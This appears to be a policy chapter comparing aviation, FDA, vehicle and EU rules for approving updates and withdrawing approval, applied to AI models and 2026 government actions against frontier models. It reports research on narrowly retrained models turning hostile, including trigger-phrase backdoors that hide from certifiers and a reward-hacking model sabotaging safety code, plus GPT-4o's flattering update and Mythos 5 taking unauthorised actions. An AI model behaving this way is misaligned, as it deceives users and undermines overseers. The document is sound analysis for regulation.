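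There is encouraging evidence for random assignment from outside AI. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013, some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than an evaluator's judgement about a new AI model.

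Under pooled funding, either developers pay into a common fund or the government pays, and someone else distributes the money. Without it, independence is hard to arrange because the market is so small. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their firm's fees. An evaluator that worked only for five frontier developers would receive an average of 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other clients.

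But pooled funding does not guarantee evaluators access to models. The British government funds UK AISI, which still could not examine Mythos 5.1. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to examine its next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one, whoever funds the evaluator. A law that gave the assigned evaluator a right of access, and treated an unjustified refusal as a failed review, would reduce that pressure more than changing who pays.

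Ratings could help buyers and regulators tell careful evaluators from careless ones. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. This is easier to judge than whether they were right, because the disasters they try to prevent may never happen or may take years to appear. But an evaluator could write an excellent report on the wrong test, so the rating body would need to reopen some reviews and repeat the work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects financial auditors' work and can punish them, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

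A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between a developer and an evaluator. It discourages evaluators from being lenient with a company that might later offer them a better-paid job, but it also excludes some of the few people who understand the newest models. Many of these people also own shares in AI companies that they cannot sell quickly because the companies are private. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose letting a recent employee do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. The lead auditor would hold no shares in the company under review and might have to sign the findings personally, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

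## Approving updates

A certifier's findings apply to the version it examined, and AI developers replace versions quickly. In 2026, Google released its four Gemini 4 models within about five weeks, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 within about four months of Mythos 5. Developers also change models without renaming them. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT.

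Aircraft change too, though more slowly. A manufacturer may build versions of one design for fifty years, adding new engines, seats and software. It could not spend five years certifying each version from scratch, so aviation authorities sort changes by how much they could affect safety.

### Minor, major and substantial changes

The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and classes every other change as major. A manufacturer can make minor changes by a method it has agreed with the FAA, without first submitting data. For a major change, it must submit the data, show that the change and everything it affects comply with the rules, explain how it showed this, and sign a statement of compliance.

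The holder of a type certificate can amend it to include a major change. Anyone else who wants to alter the design, such as a company that converts passenger aircraft to carry cargo, must apply for a supplemental type certificate. A supplemental type certificate consists of the FAA's approval of the change and the original type certificate (eCFR, *Supplemental Type Certificates*). The converter must show that the altered aircraft meets the rules, but it doesn't have to prove again that the whole aircraft is safe.

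A supplemental certificate would suit a software company that builds an agent on another developer's model. The company would have to show that its own instructions, tools and permissions are safe, and could rely on the developer's certificate for the rest. This would work only if the developer's certificate listed the conditions the model needs, such as a filter on outgoing messages.

The largest changes require a new type certificate. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) calls a change "substantial" when most of the existing evidence of compliance no longer applies to the changed aircraft. A long series of smaller changes can also add up to a substantial change.

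### When a derivative must meet current rules

When a manufacturer updates an old design, the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, must by default meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies. It may use earlier rules if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, or that complying with a newer rule would be impractical or add little to safety. Parts that the change doesn't affect can also stay under the earlier rules. One aircraft may therefore combine a wing certified under this year's rules with doors certified under rules several decades old. The 737 MAX was certified as a derivative of a 1960s design.

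A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. For example, adding cabin pressurisation to an aircraft that the FAA certified without it invalidates one of those assumptions.

The FAA has two rules to stop a manufacturer from making a large change look like several small ones. First, it considers related changes together. A longer fuselage makes an aircraft heavier, and the extra weight may require more powerful engines, so the FAA judges all three as one change. Second, it adds up successive changes. If a manufacturer proposes a 5% increase in weight after earlier increases of 3% and 4%, and the certification basis hasn't been updated since, the FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12%.

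Deciding which parts a change affects can be difficult. The FAA gives the example of adding a fuel tank and equipment to condition the fuel. The existing tanks do not change, but the aircraft now transfers fuel and measures its quantity differently, so the manufacturer may have to show again that the whole fuel system complies.

Such connections have multiplied as manufacturers have integrated systems that used to be separate. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to review its rules for changed aircraft, and the committee that did the review consisted mainly of industry representatives. In its *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), the committee judged that the existing guidance had not been written with this pace of integration in mind.

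The committee made 28 further recommendations in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026). One would have manufacturers trace the affected parts repeatedly as a project develops. Another calls for comparing the finished aircraft with a designated reference design to decide whether it needs a new certificate. A group of international aviation authorities warned that the wording of one draft definition would probably alter the number of changes counted as significant, perhaps reducing it. The committee replaced the definition with a simpler one.

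### Limiting the retest after a software change

Aviation engineers use a change impact analysis to decide what to retest when software changes. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells developers to determine the extent of the change, what it affects, and which checks will show that the software still performs its function. They must also review the software's service record and plan how to resolve any safety problems. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) adds that the analysis should cover development tools, hardware, interfaces, settings that switch functions on or off, and unedited code that the change affects.

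Suppose a manufacturer wants its landing-gear warning to sound below 700 feet instead of 500. Its engineers find everything in the program that uses this threshold, which might be the warning and a message on a cockpit display, and retest both. They don't need to retest the radio software because they can show that it never uses the threshold.

The manufacturer must also decide whether the change is major. EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, which contains the European rules on changes, sets a test for software whose failure could have at least a "major" effect. Under this test, changing the executable code of level A or B software is a major change, unless the manufacturer only moves a setting within a range it has already verified. If the original tests covered warnings between 300 and 1,000 feet, moving the warning from 500 to 700 feet would not count as major under this test.

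EASA has separate criteria for cybersecurity. A change that could allow unauthorised access to an aircraft's systems is major if the manufacturer would need to address the resulting danger. Two of EASA's examples are opening a new connection between a closely controlled system and a more open one, and modifying the security control between them. Developers can make similar changes to an AI agent.

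Change impact analysis works because engineers can see how one part of a program depends on another. Retraining a neural network can change every weight at once, and no engineer can identify the weights that handle Polish emails and show that the other weights don't affect those emails. In *New ATM Requirement*, slides from 2024 on certifying AI for air traffic management, the FAA treats a retrained system as a follow-on certification project, in which the applicant can reuse old documents that still apply. The FAA also suggests recording the datasets and trained weights as controlled items, and notes that repeatable tests may be possible only for AI that stays fixed.

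Even without an update, a model can become less reliable because the world around it changes. A model trained on last year's air traffic may do worse when airlines introduce new routes. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes monitoring for this drift as one of its safety checks, but finds that guidance for AI already in service is still vague or left to developers and operators. Attackers cause similar drift for an email agent each time they invent a new kind of hidden instruction.

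### Change control plans for medical devices

Makers of medical AI want to retrain their products as hospitals collect more data. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, generally requires a new submission when a company changes a device after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting companies describe future changes in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan". Congress authorised these plans in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The Act added section 515C to the existing drug and device law, under which a company needs no supplemental application for a change that follows its authorised plan. The FDA notes that the section covers all types of device, not only those with AI.

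The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists three parts that a plan should have:

- the modifications the company intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

The agency reviews the plan together with the device. An authorised plan becomes part of the device's description, and the company must follow it exactly, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The company needs a new submission to make a change that the plan doesn't list, or a listed change that fails the plan's tests.

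Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis without surgery, has been through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developer updated the diagnostic model under the plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease in whom it correctly rules it out). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. The developer also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

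The fixed targets are the best feature of this plan. If each version could instead be two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could make the device ten points worse without failing any comparison. Fibresolve's overall accuracy cannot slip below the original targets in this way, but its results for particular groups might get worse gradually, because the developer compares those with the previous version.

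Retesting also gives a developer more chances to pass by luck. An email agent with a leak rate of one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-email test. But if the developer trains 14 such versions and tests them all, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. A plan for AI agents should therefore limit the number of attempts or require the developer to report the failed ones.

Few companies use these plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the agency had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most makers of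 AI devices do without a plan, which they called a "missed opportunity" (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

Radiology suits the method because an image-reading device usually has one task, and doctors can often establish the right answer by other means. The developer of a general assistant could easily list "retrain the model" as a planned change, but writing the tests would be much harder because they would have to cover everything the assistant does that could cause harm.

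### Software updates in cars

Carmakers send software to vehicles over the internet, much as AI developers update their products. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to vehicles in the countries that apply it. The European Union has required new vehicle types to comply since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't apply the regulation, and its carmakers certify their own vehicles.

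An approval authority first examines how the manufacturer manages updates. The manufacturer must be able to identify each version of the relevant software, work out which other systems depend on it, and find the vehicles that need the update. It must also record whether an update affects an approved system or adds a function that the vehicle lacked when it was approved. If the authority finds these procedures satisfactory, it gives the manufacturer a certificate that lasts up to three years.

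The authority also checks the vehicle itself. The vehicle must reject updates that someone has tampered with. If an over-the-air installation fails, the vehicle must go back to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the owner about an over-the-air update beforehand.

If a carmaker changes the steering software in a way that could alter the results of the official steering test, it must ask the authority to extend the existing approval or grant a new one. It must then give the software a new identification number, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. If the carmaker only redesigns the map display, it records why the change doesn't affect any approval and sends out the update.

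An AI regulator could easily adopt the identification number. It would let a customer check that the agent in use is the one the certifier examined, which is usually impossible today. The number would have to change whenever the agent's weights, instructions, tools, permissions or filters change, because altering any of these can make the agent more dangerous.

The main weakness of Regulation 156 is that the manufacturer decides whether an update affects an approval. The authority audits how the manufacturer makes these decisions but doesn't see every one. A carmaker can usually predict whether new map graphics will affect the steering, but AI developers have a poor record of predicting what an update will do.

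### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to the FDA's plans. It requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification to a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

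A provider can avoid repeated assessments if its technical documentation describes future changes and how the system will stay compliant. The Act mentions this option specifically for systems that continue to learn in use. For example, the maker of a recruitment tool might plan to retrain it every month and to stop if its error rates for men and women differ by more than two percentage points. Retraining within that limit would not need a new assessment, but using the tool to choose employees for dismissal would, because that is a different purpose.

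The FDA reviews a company's planned changes, but under the Act usually nobody outside the company does, so a provider could write a plan broad enough to cover almost any update. The Act also exempts many systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, until their makers significantly change the design. Like the old rules for derivative aircraft, this exemption gives companies a reason to describe their changes as small.

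The European Commission published separate guidelines for general-purpose models in July 2025. When a developer continues to train its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This threshold is easy to apply, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

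### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

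OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including fresher data and better use of the feedback and memories ChatGPT collects from users. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The company believed the combination had weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery under control.

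The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before, but none of its release tests measured it. The company released the update because the measured results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

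An FDA-style plan would probably have allowed the update too, since the model met every target OpenAI had set. Asking users for their opinion was misleading because many of them enjoy flattery, even though it is a fault in the model. The FAA's practice of judging related changes together would have been more useful, but someone would first have had to recognise that the changes were related.

### Narrow retraining with broad effects

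A planned change can affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none.

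To find out what caused the effect, the researchers also trained another copy on the same flawed code, but with requests that said the code was for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the flawed code alone cannot have been the cause. Other copies learned to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. These gave hostile answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a certifier who didn't know the phrase would have seen almost no hostile answers.

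Later work produced the same effect in other ways. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous extreme-sports advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers were harmful, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It then tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

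These experiments undermine the assumption behind change impact analysis, because a reviewer who looked only at the training data would have concluded that only the programming tests needed repeating. They also show why the Commission's computing threshold can miss important changes, since training on 6,000 short examples takes a tiny fraction of the computing that produced GPT-4o. But they do not give a failure rate for ordinary updates. Betley and colleagues chose training data with a harmful pattern, and their 20% applies to questions they selected for bringing out the effect. A developer that retrains an agent on well-written Polish emails has no particular reason to expect hostility.

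A better way to limit retesting might one day be to compare patterns of activity inside a model before and after an update, and concentrate on whatever had changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns inside the retrained models that were associated with the hostile answers, and restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Nobody has yet shown that such patterns would reveal every kind of harm.

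### Repeating all the tests

If a developer cannot show which behaviour an update affects, the cautious approach is to repeat every test. This is impractical for an aircraft manufacturer but sometimes practical for an AI developer. If the email agent handles one test email a minute, 1,000 copies can handle 30,000 in half an hour. A certifier could require a full retest of every new set of weights without a noticeable delay.

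Tests that involve people are slow. A trial in which novices plan a biology project might take months, and the developer may have replaced the model twice by then. The certifier could run quick automated tests of biological knowledge on every update and repeat the trial only when the score had risen by a set amount. It should measure the rise from the model that went through the last trial, not from the previous update, because small rises can add up to a large one. The FAA adds up increases in weight for the same reason.

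Even repeating every test can only reveal faults that someone has already thought to look for. OpenAI could have repeated its April tests and still missed the flattery, because none of them measured it. A developer can reduce this risk by releasing an update to a few users first and having someone read samples of the conversations, instead of relying on whether users like the result. A limited release is harder to justify for changes that could help an attacker, since the attacker might be among the first users.

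### Sorting five updates

Suppose the developer of the email agent makes five updates in one month:

1. It replaces the weights with a retrained version that writes better Polish.
2. It adds a standing instruction to finish tasks without asking the user wherever possible.
3. It gives the agent a new tool, access to the customer's payment system.
4. It weakens the attachment filter, because customers complained about blocked emails.
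5. It gives the model ten times as much computing time for each answer.

To compare the schemes, suppose also that an error by the agent could do as much harm as a fault in level B aircraft software. An FDA-style plan lets the developer retrain the model and adjust the filter, as long as the agent stays within its limit of one leak in 10,000. Suppose the customer uses the agent to sort job applications, which brings it under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Finally, suppose the agent's developer also trains the model and is large enough to be covered by Anthropic's proposed framework, which requires a new system card for a materially more capable or less protected model.

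| Update | Aviation's rules | FDA-style plan | EU AI Act | Anthropic's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Major change; full retest | Allowed if the agent passes the leak test | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | New card only if materially more capable in a listed risk |
| Changed instruction | Major if it appreciably affects operation | New submission | New assessment likely if unplanned, because people have less control | Probably no new card |
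| Payment tool | Major, and probably significant | New submission | New assessment if it changes the purpose or affects compliance | Unclear |
| Weakened filter | Major, because it alters a security control | Allowed if the agent passes the leak test | New assessment if unplanned and security falls short | No new card, because the filter guards against ordinary leaks |
| More computing time | Minor if earlier tests covered it | New submission | Probably no new assessment | New card possible, though the model is the same |

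Aviation's rules are the strictest overall, but they depend on engineers predicting an update's effects before they test it. The changed instruction is the update most likely to get past them, because it is a single sentence that a reviewer might take for a matter of style. But it may cause the agent to stop asking before it writes to a new address. The exception for settings within a verified range could also let through new weights that nobody has verified in combination. A developer could argue, correctly, that weights are only settings and that every new value lies within the range of the old ones.

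The FDA-style plan has the clearest boundary, since anyone can check whether a change is on the list. But it misses behaviour that its tests don't measure. For example, the retrained agent might pass the leak test and write excellent Polish, yet have started granting refunds to any customer who sounds angry.

Under the EU test, the provider would judge most of the five updates itself. If it had planned for weaker filter settings from the start, it could avoid a new assessment when it made that change. The extra computing time would probably make the agent more accurate at sorting applications, so it would not call compliance into question. If the extra time also made the underlying model better at breaking into computer networks, the separate rules on general-purpose models would cover that.

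Anthropic designed its trigger for catastrophic risks, so it does not cover leaked contracts or mistaken payments. Even within its four areas, small improvements can add up without triggering a new card, a gap that the FAA has closed. This is because the developer compares a new model's abilities only with those of the most capable model it has already released. If "materially" means 15% better on a test of hacking, four releases that each improve the score by 5% would raise it by about 22% in total without requiring a new card. The part about safeguards is better protected against small steps, because a developer must compare a new model's safeguards with those of any earlier model that was at least comparably capable. Neither part requires the developer to wait for approval.

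The framework is also unclear about updates that don't change the model's weights. Its introduction calls for a system card when a developer releases a model or adds "a major new capability", which might include the payment tool, but the detailed provision mentions only the deployment of a model. The framework is equally unclear about extra computing time, which can make a model more capable. A certifier could handle this as EASA handles the landing-gear warning, by testing the agent at the highest amount of computing the developer expects to offer and requiring a new check for anything above it.

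## Refusing, limiting and withdrawing approval

A product can pass every test before approval and still prove dangerous in use. The FAA certified the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 airliner in 1971 and suspended the certificate in 1979, after a crash that killed 273 people. Suspension is the most drastic of several measures the FAA can take after approval, and the law sets out a procedure for each. The US has no such law for AI models, but in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them.

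### How aviation authorities learn about defects

Under the eCFR, a manufacturer has 24 hours to tell the FAA once it determines that a defect in its product has caused any of 13 listed occurrences. The list includes engine failures, fires caused by faulty equipment, and structural faults that interfere with control of the aircraft. The manufacturer must also report a defect that could cause one of these occurrences.

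The 24 hours start only when the manufacturer reaches its conclusion, so a company can investigate slowly without missing the deadline. Reports from airlines and pilots partly make up for this. Airlines must also report serious faults. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise those who promptly report an accidental violation.

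After an accident, separate investigators look for the cause, following international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The investigators' sole objective is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates independently of the FAA. People suing for damages may not use its accident reports as evidence, which gives engineers less reason to withhold information. The NTSB can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to order them.

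### Airworthiness directives and groundings

The FAA's usual remedy is an airworthiness directive, a binding rule on how owners must correct a fault in a type of aircraft, engine or other product. Before issuing one, the agency must find that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. Anyone who operates an aircraft without complying breaks the law.

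How much the FAA consults the public depends on the urgency. Normally, it publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues the final rule. If owners must finish the repair within 60 days, the agency can adopt the rule at once and take comments afterwards, according to the FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to all known owners and operators, and the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* explains that the directive binds each of them on receipt.

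Some directives ground a whole fleet by forbidding flight until each aircraft passes an inspection. After an engine separated from an MD-11 cargo jet in Louisville in November 2025, the FAA grounded the MD-11 and then the related DC-10. Airways' *FAA grounds MD-11, DC-10, MD-10* reports that owners could make special flights, such as one to a repair base, only under narrow conditions. Such a directive leaves the type certificate in force, and each aircraft can return to service once its owner has done the required work.

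### Suspending the DC-10's certificate

If the design is in doubt, the FAA can suspend or revoke the type certificate. Under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), it must investigate, decide that safety and the public interest require the action, and tell the holder why. The holder normally has 15 days to answer, according to the eCFR's *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board*. It can then appeal to the NTSB, which need not accept the FAA's account of the facts and must decide within 60 days. The certificate stays valid during the appeal.

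In an emergency, the FAA can act before hearing from the company. The company then has 48 hours to dispute that there is an emergency, and the NTSB must rule on that dispute within five days. Congress added this quick review in 2000, so McDonnell Douglas could not use it in 1979.

On May 25 of that year, the left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing tore off American Airlines Flight 191 as the plane took off from Chicago. The FAA ordered inspections three days later and extended them twice as inspectors found cracks in other aircraft. Mechanics had been removing the engine and pylon as one unit with a forklift, although the manufacturer recommended removing them separately. The FAA's chief at first grounded only the DC-10s serviced with this shortcut, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, and a passengers' association went to court to ground the rest.

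On June 6, after a federal judge had sided with the passengers, the FAA suspended the type certificate. The agency cited the cracks and a preliminary review of the original certification data, and concluded that the aircraft "may not" meet the rules, without claiming to have proved the design unsafe. Time reported that McDonnell Douglas called the decision "extreme and unwarranted" and said the defects had appeared only on an earlier version of the aircraft.

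The suspension grounded 138 aircraft at eight American airlines for 37 days, according to The Air Current's *Searching for 40-year-old lessons for Boeing in the grounding of the DC-10*. In July, a judge hearing an airline's appeal said he would lift the suspension in 48 hours unless the FAA appealed to the full safety board. The FAA's lawyer replied that the agency would appeal, and that a separate order would keep the aircraft grounded anyway (Bloxham, *Blow to DC10 hopes*, 1979).

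The FAA lifted the suspension on July 13 with conditions. Airlines had to inspect the pylons repeatedly and improve the system that warns pilots of a stall. An aircraft also became unairworthy if mechanics reinstalled the engine and pylon as one unit. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the FAA had broken the law by keeping foreign-registered DC-10s out of American airspace, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court says FAA exceeded authority in DC-10 ban*. The ruling came too late to help the foreign airlines, which is a reason to set short deadlines for appeals.

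### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases.

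The order gives no official the power to refuse a release, and it expressly bars using this part of it to create a mandatory licence. Developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

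### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. A US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The department's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The rule also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

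The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

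On June 26, the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restriction on Fable 5. A June 30 letter ended the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. By its account, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix any flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would stop all new releases, because all developers' safeguards have narrower weaknesses.

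Anthropic had an interest in this account, and the government has not published evidence outsiders could use to check it. But there is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Drafting a public rule would have taken months, during which attackers could have used the bypass, and a detailed explanation might have taught more people how to use it.

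The government's known concern was that people would misuse the models. But during UK AISI's test in July, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real organisations without any user asking it to. An authority that restores a model after fixing one fault still needs to look for others, as the FAA did when it added the stall-warning requirement for the DC-10.

### Whether export law covers a chatbot

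The Commerce Department cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The statute behind the first power specifically mentions informing a company by letter as a way to impose an interim control, which supports the government's position. But the control must cover a technology that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment. The second power is tied to particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which the department used it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

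Using a model over the internet also may not count as an export, because the user receives answers while the weights stay on the developer's computers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the present law does not cover it.

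An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Such a case is hard to bring because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. The department lifted the restriction before a court could have fully considered the arguments.

| | Emergency suspension of a type certificate | Directive of June 12, 2026 |
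|---|---|---|
| Standard | Published airworthiness rules and a finding that safety requires action | No published technical standard for models |
| Reasons | The FAA must state them before it acts | No specific details in the letter, according to Anthropic |
| Hearing beforehand | Not required | None |
| Independent review | NTSB rules on the emergency within 5 days and on the appeal within 60 | No equivalent body or deadline |
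| Return to service | When the design meets the rules | When the Commerce Secretary decides |

The lack of a prior hearing is not unusual, since the FAA can also act first in an emergency. The cases differ more in what happened afterwards, because McDonnell Douglas could read the rules its aircraft allegedly broke and knew what it had to show, while Anthropic could only negotiate. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

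### Free speech and licensing

A law requiring a licence for every frontier model might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt court review.

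In 1999, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to export licences for encryption software in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. It treated the source code as speech and found the licensing system unconstitutional. The court later withdrew this decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any new ruling. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but said that judges must also consider what the code does and the government's interest in national security.

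Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to AI. Programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. A developer who publishes weights for anyone to study probably has a stronger claim than one who sells access to a service.

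The purpose of the rule matters too. A limit on a model's ability to break into hospitals' computers resembles a safety rule for a tool, while a limit on its political answers would be censorship. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, warns that officials could secretly demand limits on political answers as a condition of release. A licensing law would be easier to defend if it listed the dangerous abilities it covered, set a deadline for decisions and gave developers quick access to a judge. These protections would also make the scheme more like the FAA's.

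### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government had asked for the limited release. According to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch on July 8.

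OpenAI could legally have refused this request, but refusing would have been risky because the government had shut off a competitor's two best models two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often opposes the administration, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". Its evidence for this comes largely from OpenAI's own statements, so it does not depend on the think tank's politics. The think tank also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one president can decide in secret, without authority from Congress, who gets the most powerful models and when.

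The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two assessments are not independent.

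The government may have good reasons to keep some tests secret, since developers could train models to do well on published questions. It could still publish the procedure, including how long each step takes, who decides, what reasons the developer will receive and how the developer can appeal.

### Limiting use instead of banning it

GPT-5.6's first release was a limited approval, since the government restricted who could use the model but did not keep it off the market. Regulators can also restrict where a product operates. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and also paused its driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country.

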